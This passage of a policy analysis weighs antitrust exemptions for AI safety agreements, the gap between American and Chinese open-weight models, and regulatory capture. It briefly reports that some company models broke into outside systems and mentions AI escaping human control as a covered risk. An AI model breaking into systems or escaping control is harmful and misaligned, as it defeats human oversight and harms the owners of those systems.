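The federal National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research some protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to qualifying projects, and companies that notify the government in advance can be made to pay only for the actual harm they cause. In 2004 Congress extended similar protection to organisations that develop standards through open and balanced procedures, but not to the companies that take part. An AI standards body could qualify for this protection, but OpenAI and Google could still be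 liable for what they agreed to in its meetings.

The research law excludes agreements that restrict output, so it does little for the last three agreements in the table. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes extending the law to cover restrictions that respond to a specific danger, provided they are temporary and open to review.

### The Banks and Schiff bill

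Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a broader exemption on 23 July 2026. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presents it as a defense against Chinese espionage, including distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. The bill itself, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), also covers AI that could help to build weapons of mass destruction, disrupt critical infrastructure, escape human control, or improve itself in a way that creates one of the other dangers.

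The bill would protect companies that exchange information and help one another against these risks. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the training, development or release of AI, as long as the companies first told the Justice Department in writing which risk they were addressing and how far the restriction would go. They wouldn't need the department's approval.

All five agreements could qualify, although a general limit on capability would be the hardest to tie to a specific risk. A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of its conduct had another purpose. That could be awkward for companies that also want to protect their profits. A plaintiff could quote Amodei's September remark about not "sacrificing commercial advantage". Amodei could fairly answer that keeping a commercial position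 was a condition for agreeing to slow down, not the reason for it.

The government could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove their case, or if the agreement was likely to increase the covered risks overall. A pause could increase those risks by helping a less careful developer catch up.

The bill is weaker on public accountability. The department would have to keep companies' notices from the public, even when someone files a freedom of information request. Four companies could lawfully agree to halt a kind of research for a year without customers learning why the companies' models had stopped improving. Congress could fix this by requiring a public version of each notice with the dangerous technical details removed. The bill also sets no maximum length for a restriction.

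The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026), and members of both parties introduced a version in the House. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported in September that senators had also secured a narrow exemption earlier in the annual defense policy bill. AI companies were still asking Congress for protection in October.

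Even an exemption that passes may not last. Banks and Schiff modeled their exemption on a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. A stopgap keeps that law in force until 11 December 2026, and industry groups want Congress to extend it to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). An AI company would be reluctant to join a long slowdown if its legal protection might expire partway through.

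### Do companies need an exemption?

Supporters of an exemption have some direct evidence that fear of lawsuits discourages cooperation. In testimony quoted by Just Security, Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, said that antitrust concerns had made its members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". AI companies have a strong commercial reason to stop others from copying their models, so if they aren't cooperating even on that, legal risk is probably a real obstacle. Their failure to agree on a slowdown is weaker evidence, because many of them may not want one.

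But Meserole's members would benefit from an exemption, and the Just Security piece comes from people who helped develop the proposal behind the bill. They acknowledge that competition and personal rivalries also keep the companies apart. Fear of lawsuits doesn't stop all cooperation, since OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 and OpenAI went ahead with its September talks without a waiver. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

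Critics doubt the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a "ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. FTC Chair Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration later dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

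A company can sincerely ask for both an exemption and a law, because companies could start an agreement within weeks, while a law might take years. Amodei has since asked for a federal law that would limit Anthropic's own speed, which would make an exemption for that limit largely unnecessary. This is evidence against the charge that Anthropic's request is a ruse, but it is little evidence about the other companies' motives. Even a sincere company can still profit from a cartel.

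In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), law professor Zephyr Teachout argues that companies can share safety information without colluding, and that the threat of lawsuits already discourages them and their investors from building dangerous products. Teachout adds that if the largest companies could collude, they could protect themselves from that pressure, whatever their motives. This is a good reason for an antitrust exemption to leave liability for accidents intact, as the Banks and Schiff bill does by dealing only with antitrust law. But liability is a weak deterrent against the largest disasters, and sharing information doesn't help a company that is afraid to slow down alone.

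In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One wanted quick answers to requests for business review letters, and warned that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought *Professional Engineers* might prevent courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all. That expert still preferred guidance, because officials can change it more easily than Congress can change a law. At least one was open to an exemption.

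The Chamber quotes seven anonymous answers and describes the balance of opinion with words like "most" and "several" instead of numbers. The survey is a useful collection of arguments but weak evidence of what antitrust lawyers in general think. Guidance, the experts' preferred remedy, would probably be enough for incident reports and common tests. But if companies agreed to a delay or a limit on capability, it would leave them open to the kind of lawsuit that four companies already face.

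### How European law differs

The European Union's ban on cartels, Article 101 of its main treaty, expressly covers agreements that limit "technical development". A pact to slow AI progress would therefore be at least as suspect in Europe as in the United States. But the same article allows an agreement that brings economic or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. An agreement on a common safety test could meet these conditions more easily than a pact to slow down, because the purpose of such a pact is to delay technical progress.

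The EU also has a special rule for joint research. According to the passage Felstead quotes from it, cooperation is most likely to bring progress when companies contribute complementary skills or assets. The rule automatically protects competitors only if their combined market share is no more than 25 percent, which the leading AI companies together would probably exceed. Companies above that limit can still argue that their project meets the general conditions.

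In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler wasn't fined because it had revealed the cartel. Unlike the carmakers, who held back technology that would have protected the public, AI companies would say they were holding back technology that might endanger it. But the case shows that companies that obey a safety law can still break competition law by agreeing not to exceed its requirements. An exemption from Congress wouldn't bind the Commission, so American companies that slowed down together under the Banks and Schiff bill could still face a European case over the models they sell in Europe.

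## Companies outside the rules: Chinese, open-weight and smaller developers

American companies that agree to slow down, with or without protection from antitrust law, will still have rivals that haven't agreed to anything. The strongest are Chinese developers such as Z.ai, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish many of their models as open weights. Many of the rules also don't cover smaller American developers. In the two-company model above, a rival outside the agreement made cheating more tempting. In practice, the temptation depends on how close the outsiders are in capability and how much business they could take.

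### How far behind the outsiders are

In the first section's example, the outsider, company C, was 180 days behind the leader. Testers estimate the real gap by taking a new outside model and checking when an American company first released one as good. The table uses results from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI); *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, the US government's testing center; and *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

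| Tester and subject | Outside model | American equivalent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, overall capability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, overall capability | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | Best closed models | 4 months on average |
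| Epoch AI, cyber capability | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Best closed models | 6 to 7 months |

The gap has narrowed in cybersecurity, where AISI measured it at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It hasn't clearly narrowed overall. Epoch AI's average was about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

Some tests show a longer gap. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *How far behind are open models* noted that in November 2025 METR had rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 on a par with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released about nine months earlier. Other tests suggest that outsiders can catch up faster on particular skills. In May 2026 Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the latest Anthropic and OpenAI models on key benchmarks (Axios' *AI race splits in two as China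 wages open-weight insurgency* (2026)).

A lead of four to seven months is a reasonable working estimate. If C keeps to its old schedule, a 30-day wait would use up a quarter of a four-month lead or a seventh of a seven-month lead. In the first section's extreme case, where work on the next model stops during every review, C would catch up after four generations instead of six.

But C might also slow down if the leaders did. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Developers with less computing power have more reason to copy. If half of C's progress came from imitating the leaders' latest models, delaying those models by 30 days might delay C by 15 days, so C would gain only 15 days on the leaders. Nobody has measured how much of Chinese progress depends on copying,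 though this greatly affects how much ground the leaders would lose by slowing down.

All of these estimates also compare released models. In July, Altman was showing officials what OpenAI's unreleased Astra models could do, so a company's lead in internal models can be longer than its lead in released ones. A rule that delays only the release shortens the lead in released models but has little effect on the internal lead.

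### Who uses Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They found companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the trend to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion replacing.

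IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how the three companies that the committees studied use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. DoorDash has spent at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs on each of 25 families of Chinese models that it has deployed. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot. This became public only after an independent developer worked it out.

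Three companies can't show how common this is, but spending data suggest a modest shift. Among the American businesses that Ramp tracks, 6.1 percent of those paying for AI in July paid for platforms that serve open-weight models, up from 4.5 percent in January (Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026)). Some of those businesses were using American open-weight models, but companies that download a model and run it on their own servers may not appear in the figures.

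The price differences between American and Chinese models are much larger than the cost of any safeguard. AISI calculated that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on cyber tasks that both models always solved. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use advertised prices, so actual bills may differ. If Anthropic's price included the full 23.7 percent increase in computing from its first safety filters, removing them would reduce the $15.17 to about $12.26, still twice the price of GLM-5.2. The later filters account for only about 15 cents. American companies would therefore lose customers to Chinese models even if they had no safety obligations.

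Some American companies have responded to Chinese competition by cutting prices. Liu (2026) reports in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* that OpenAI reduced the price of two versions of GPT-5.6 by 80 and 20 percent, and that Anthropic dropped a planned increase for Sonnet 5. Cheaper computing may explain part of these cuts, but cuts this large affect a company's margins far more than California's paperwork does.

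When a US company loses a customer to a Chinese open-weight model, the Chinese developer doesn't necessarily become stronger. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had paid nothing to the developers whose models they used. OpenAI may lose a sale, but Alibaba gets no money from it to train a better model. This could change, because some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. For now, BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, describes the profitability of Chinese AI as weak because developers that publish open models rely largely on future revenue. State funds and subsidised computing help developers bear their losses.

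### Which obligations cause which loss

A company can lose customers without losing its technical lead, and the reverse can happen too. The main obligations carry different risks:

| Obligation | Could customers switch? | Could outsiders catch up? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety frameworks and incident reports | Very unlikely | Only if the reports reveal useful methods |
| Filters and identity checks | Yes, especially security researchers | No, and identity checks can make copying harder |
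| Waiting 30 days to release a model | Some, if an outsider matches the company's current model | Only if the company can't use the new model in the meantime |
| Limiting the speed of development | Yes, as outside models become equally good | Yes, unless outsiders slow down too |

Cybersecurity is the clearest case of leakage from a safeguard. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights for anyone to download, which gives researchers and criminals who can't or don't want to register a good alternative. The House chairs say that removing an open model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

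### What Chinese developers have to do

Chinese developers have their own rules. Since 2023, China has required a security assessment and content review before a company offers a generative AI service to the public (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while officials assessed it, six times as long as the longest review in Trump's executive order. Once the documentation was standard, most leading Chinese models passed within weeks. By March 2025, 346 services had registered.

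These rules apply to services for the Chinese public, and Abiri notes that the government still prioritizes ideological control. A model can satisfy China's censors and still help an American criminal break into a bank. The rules therefore slow Chinese companies somewhat at home but do little to protect people who download the weights elsewhere.

In August, Z.ai also postponed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's security, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This shows that a developer outside the American rules can be willing to delay a release to improve security. But once the weights are published, Z.ai can't withdraw them if someone finds a new danger.

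The Chinese government may limit exports too. The House chairs cite reports that it has considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced models. If it did, American companies could keep using the models they had already downloaded. The restriction might stop others from switching to newer Chinese models, but it wouldn't slow Chinese research.

The United States and China have agreed on little that would slow AI development. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but this doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI. According to Abiri, both countries resisted stricter international limits, the United States because its officials expected authoritarian rivals to ignore them and China because it opposed any framework that might contain its progress. Amodei was still asking for a treaty in November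 2026, so an agreement with China to limit the speed of development remains a proposal.

### Does giving up oversight buy a lasting lead?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. That policy makes sense only if three assumptions are true:

1. A burst of unregulated speed creates a lead that rivals can't quickly close.
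2. Oversight slows companies enough to matter.
3. Being first improves a country's security by more than careless development harms it.

Abiri cites data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, as evidence against the first assumption. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and nearly twelve times as much private investment. Published research, cheaper computing and researchers who change jobs help followers catch up.

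Percentages can exaggerate how much the gap has narrowed, because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test. The gap on one popular test of general knowledge fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year, but the best American models were still months ahead in 2026. American companies have had to renew their lead with each new model. Abiri's narrower point still holds. Skipping a 30-day review adds at most 30 days to a lead of several months and doesn't make it permanent.

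Abiri's case against the second assumption is more uneven. Abiri cites the American drug regulator, whose median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress gave it more resources and deadlines. This is good evidence that a well-funded, predictable review can be faster than a badly run one, but 9.9 months is still longer than the American lead in AI. Abiri also cites Cohen and Tubb's review as confirming that environmental rules consistently drive innovation, although the most likely result in that review was no significant effect on competitiveness. Oversight does little harm to competitiveness when it consists of reports and short tests, but the evidence doesn't support the same conclusion for a long pause.

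On the third assumption, Abiri argues that racing gives adversaries the same dangerous tools a few months later. This is plausible for open-weight models. Epoch AI's researchers used one, GLM-5.3, to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. The argument is weaker for a closed model with well-protected weights, because a rival has to build its own.

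### If a short lead is enough

Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year's lead brought decisive strategic benefits. The best reply to the article is that a lead of a few months could bring them once AI speeds up its own development.

By METR's measure, the length of task a model can do doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, a company with a four-month lead has a model that can do tasks 2.2 times as long as its rival's model can. If AI researchers cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would mean tasks 16 times as long. Even if the rival still reached each level exactly four months later, the leader might use those months to do something irreversible, such as disabling the rival's data centers or securing its own systems against every attack the rival could attempt.

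Delay also sacrifices more of the advantage when progress is faster. At the current rate, waiting alone for a month would reduce the advantage from 2.2 times to 1.8. With monthly doubling, it would fall from 16 times to 8. Abiri's evidence comes from a period when people did most AI research, so someone could accept all of it and still oppose a long American pause.

One weakness of this reply is that even a 16-fold advantage on such tasks might not let one country stop another. Abiri also argues that nobody could recall or repair a misaligned AI with strategic capabilities, so the first country to reach those capabilities might have built a system it couldn't use safely. If a faster race makes that more likely, the lead could do more harm than good.

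A lead also depends on security. Suppose a rival needs 120 days to match a new model but could steal its weights after 30. Theft would shorten the lead by 90 days, while a six-week delay to protect the weights, similar to Anthropic's, would shorten it by 42. Judged only by its effect on the lead, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of theft by at least 47 percentage points. That is a large reduction, but the calculation leaves out the harm the thieves could do with the model. The case for racing is therefore much stronger against a long pause in one country than against incident reports or a short test.

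### Smaller developers and the unpublished framework

California and New York exempt developers with revenue below $500 million from the heavier duties. The highest estimate of reporting costs in the earlier section was trivial for a frontier company but would be about 4 percent of revenue for a startup earning $20 million a year. Amodei cites the threshold as a way to protect small companies, but Frazier reports in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026) that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them higher compliance burdens. Large customers, for instance, may ask every supplier for the same documents.

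Revenue is also a crude measure of danger. A company with $400 million in revenue could train a model as good at cyberattacks as one from a company with $10 billion. If the model used enough computing, the smaller company would still have to meet California's lighter duties, but not its requirements for large developers.

Small developers can't read the federal testing framework of August 2026. Officials discussed it with only a handful of companies, according to a source who spoke to Nolan. It reportedly covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that present national security risks, but the source said officials hadn't clearly defined either condition. Developers are to submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and several kinds of officials will review them. The public doesn't know which "trusted partners" get early access to the models.

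Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called this a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, objected that a rulebook doesn't protect the public if only the companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would put a civilian-led body in charge. People who disagree about how much regulation AI needs can therefore agree that the rules shouldn't be secret.

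It is unclear whom the framework helps. It burdens the leading closed developers with review and leaves out the open-weight models that compete with them, so it doesn't look like an attempt by those developers to burden smaller rivals. But the leaders know the rules, may influence how officials apply them, and can tell customers that the government has reviewed their models. Small developers would find it hard to compete with that endorsement, much as small suppliers lost business after Europe's privacy law. Publishing the definitions and letting any developer volunteer a model for review would remove much of the leaders' advantage.

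### Capture or sincere support?

Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that large American companies are warning of AI's dangers just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show whether the companies are motivated by profit or safety. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, appeared in July 2026, the same month OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, so either concern would have led a company to ask for rules that summer.

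Their opponents have interests too. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* recounts that in July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting open-weight models. Nvidia sells chips to the people who run those models. Three days later Amodei asked for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and on distillation. He did not support a ban on open weights, the rule that would have most benefited a company that sells only closed models.

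Other kinds of evidence separate the explanations better than timing does:

| What to check | Suggests capture | Suggests sincere support |
|---|---|---|
| Which models the company wants rules to cover | Cheap rivals, including ones with weak models | Any model that is equally dangerous |
| A rule that would cost it more than its rivals | It opposes the rule | It supports the rule |
| What it asks for in private | Something weaker than its public position | The same thing |
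| Free government testing for small developers | It opposes the idea | It supports the idea |

By these standards the record is mixed. Anthropic asked for disclosure rules well before 2026, supported exemptions for small companies and now wants a limit on its own speed, but the bill it circulated privately was milder than its public position. OpenAI joined the letter defending open weights, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to suppress them, but its executives have supported a political committee that lobbies for the industry. A useful test would be whether a company asks for stricter rules after a year in which cheap rivals keep taking customers but there are no serious accidents. Such a year would give it a new commercial reason to ask, but no new safety reason.

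### Ways to reduce leakage

A country can make access to its market depend on safety, as Hassabis proposes for all frontier models, including Chinese ones. This would protect careful companies from less careful rivals in that country, but not elsewhere. Users would also lose some cheap tools. DoorDash told the House committees that replacing one embedded Chinese model could take six months, though it could stop using most of the others almost immediately.

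Such a rule would be difficult to enforce, because officials can't recall a downloaded file and a customer may not know which model is inside a product. Cursor's users, for example, didn't know that it used a Moonshot model. The House chairs therefore propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models in a product and their origins. It would add paperwork for every company that sells software built on AI, including small ones.

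Procurement rules are easier to enforce. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs want, among other proposals, to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. This would raise contractors' costs. At AISI's prices, work that costs $100,000 with GLM-5.2 would cost about $248,000 with Opus 4.6, and the government would probably pay much of the difference. The rule also depends on where a model comes from, not how safe it is, so it wouldn't help a careful American company compete with a careless American one, whereas requiring safety tests of every supplier would.

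The chairs also want an American effort to build open-weight models that can compete on price. This could win back customers such as Airbnb, but wouldn't necessarily help OpenAI or Anthropic, which would face another cheap competitor. And if an American open model turned out to be dangerous, its developer couldn't withdraw it, just as Z.ai couldn't withdraw GLM-5.3.

Export controls on chips address the other kind of loss, in which outsiders catch up in capability. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* found that Chinese developers still rely on Nvidia's chips, so the controls should give the United States some influence over their progress. But Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. The controls also cost Nvidia $8 billion in sales in one quarter of 2025, and Abiri argues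 that they have pushed Chinese developers to use their chips more efficiently. The controls may give American companies more time to work on safety, but they could also make China less willing to join a common limit.

Exempting small companies keeps them in business and adds little risk, as long as their models are far from the frontier. But a small company could build a powerful model and still be exempt. Lawmakers could keep the revenue threshold for paperwork and require a short test of any model above a set level of capability, whatever its developer earns. If the developer had to pay for the test, some startups might avoid building such models. The government could pay instead, but it would need enough skilled testers that startups don't have to wait months.
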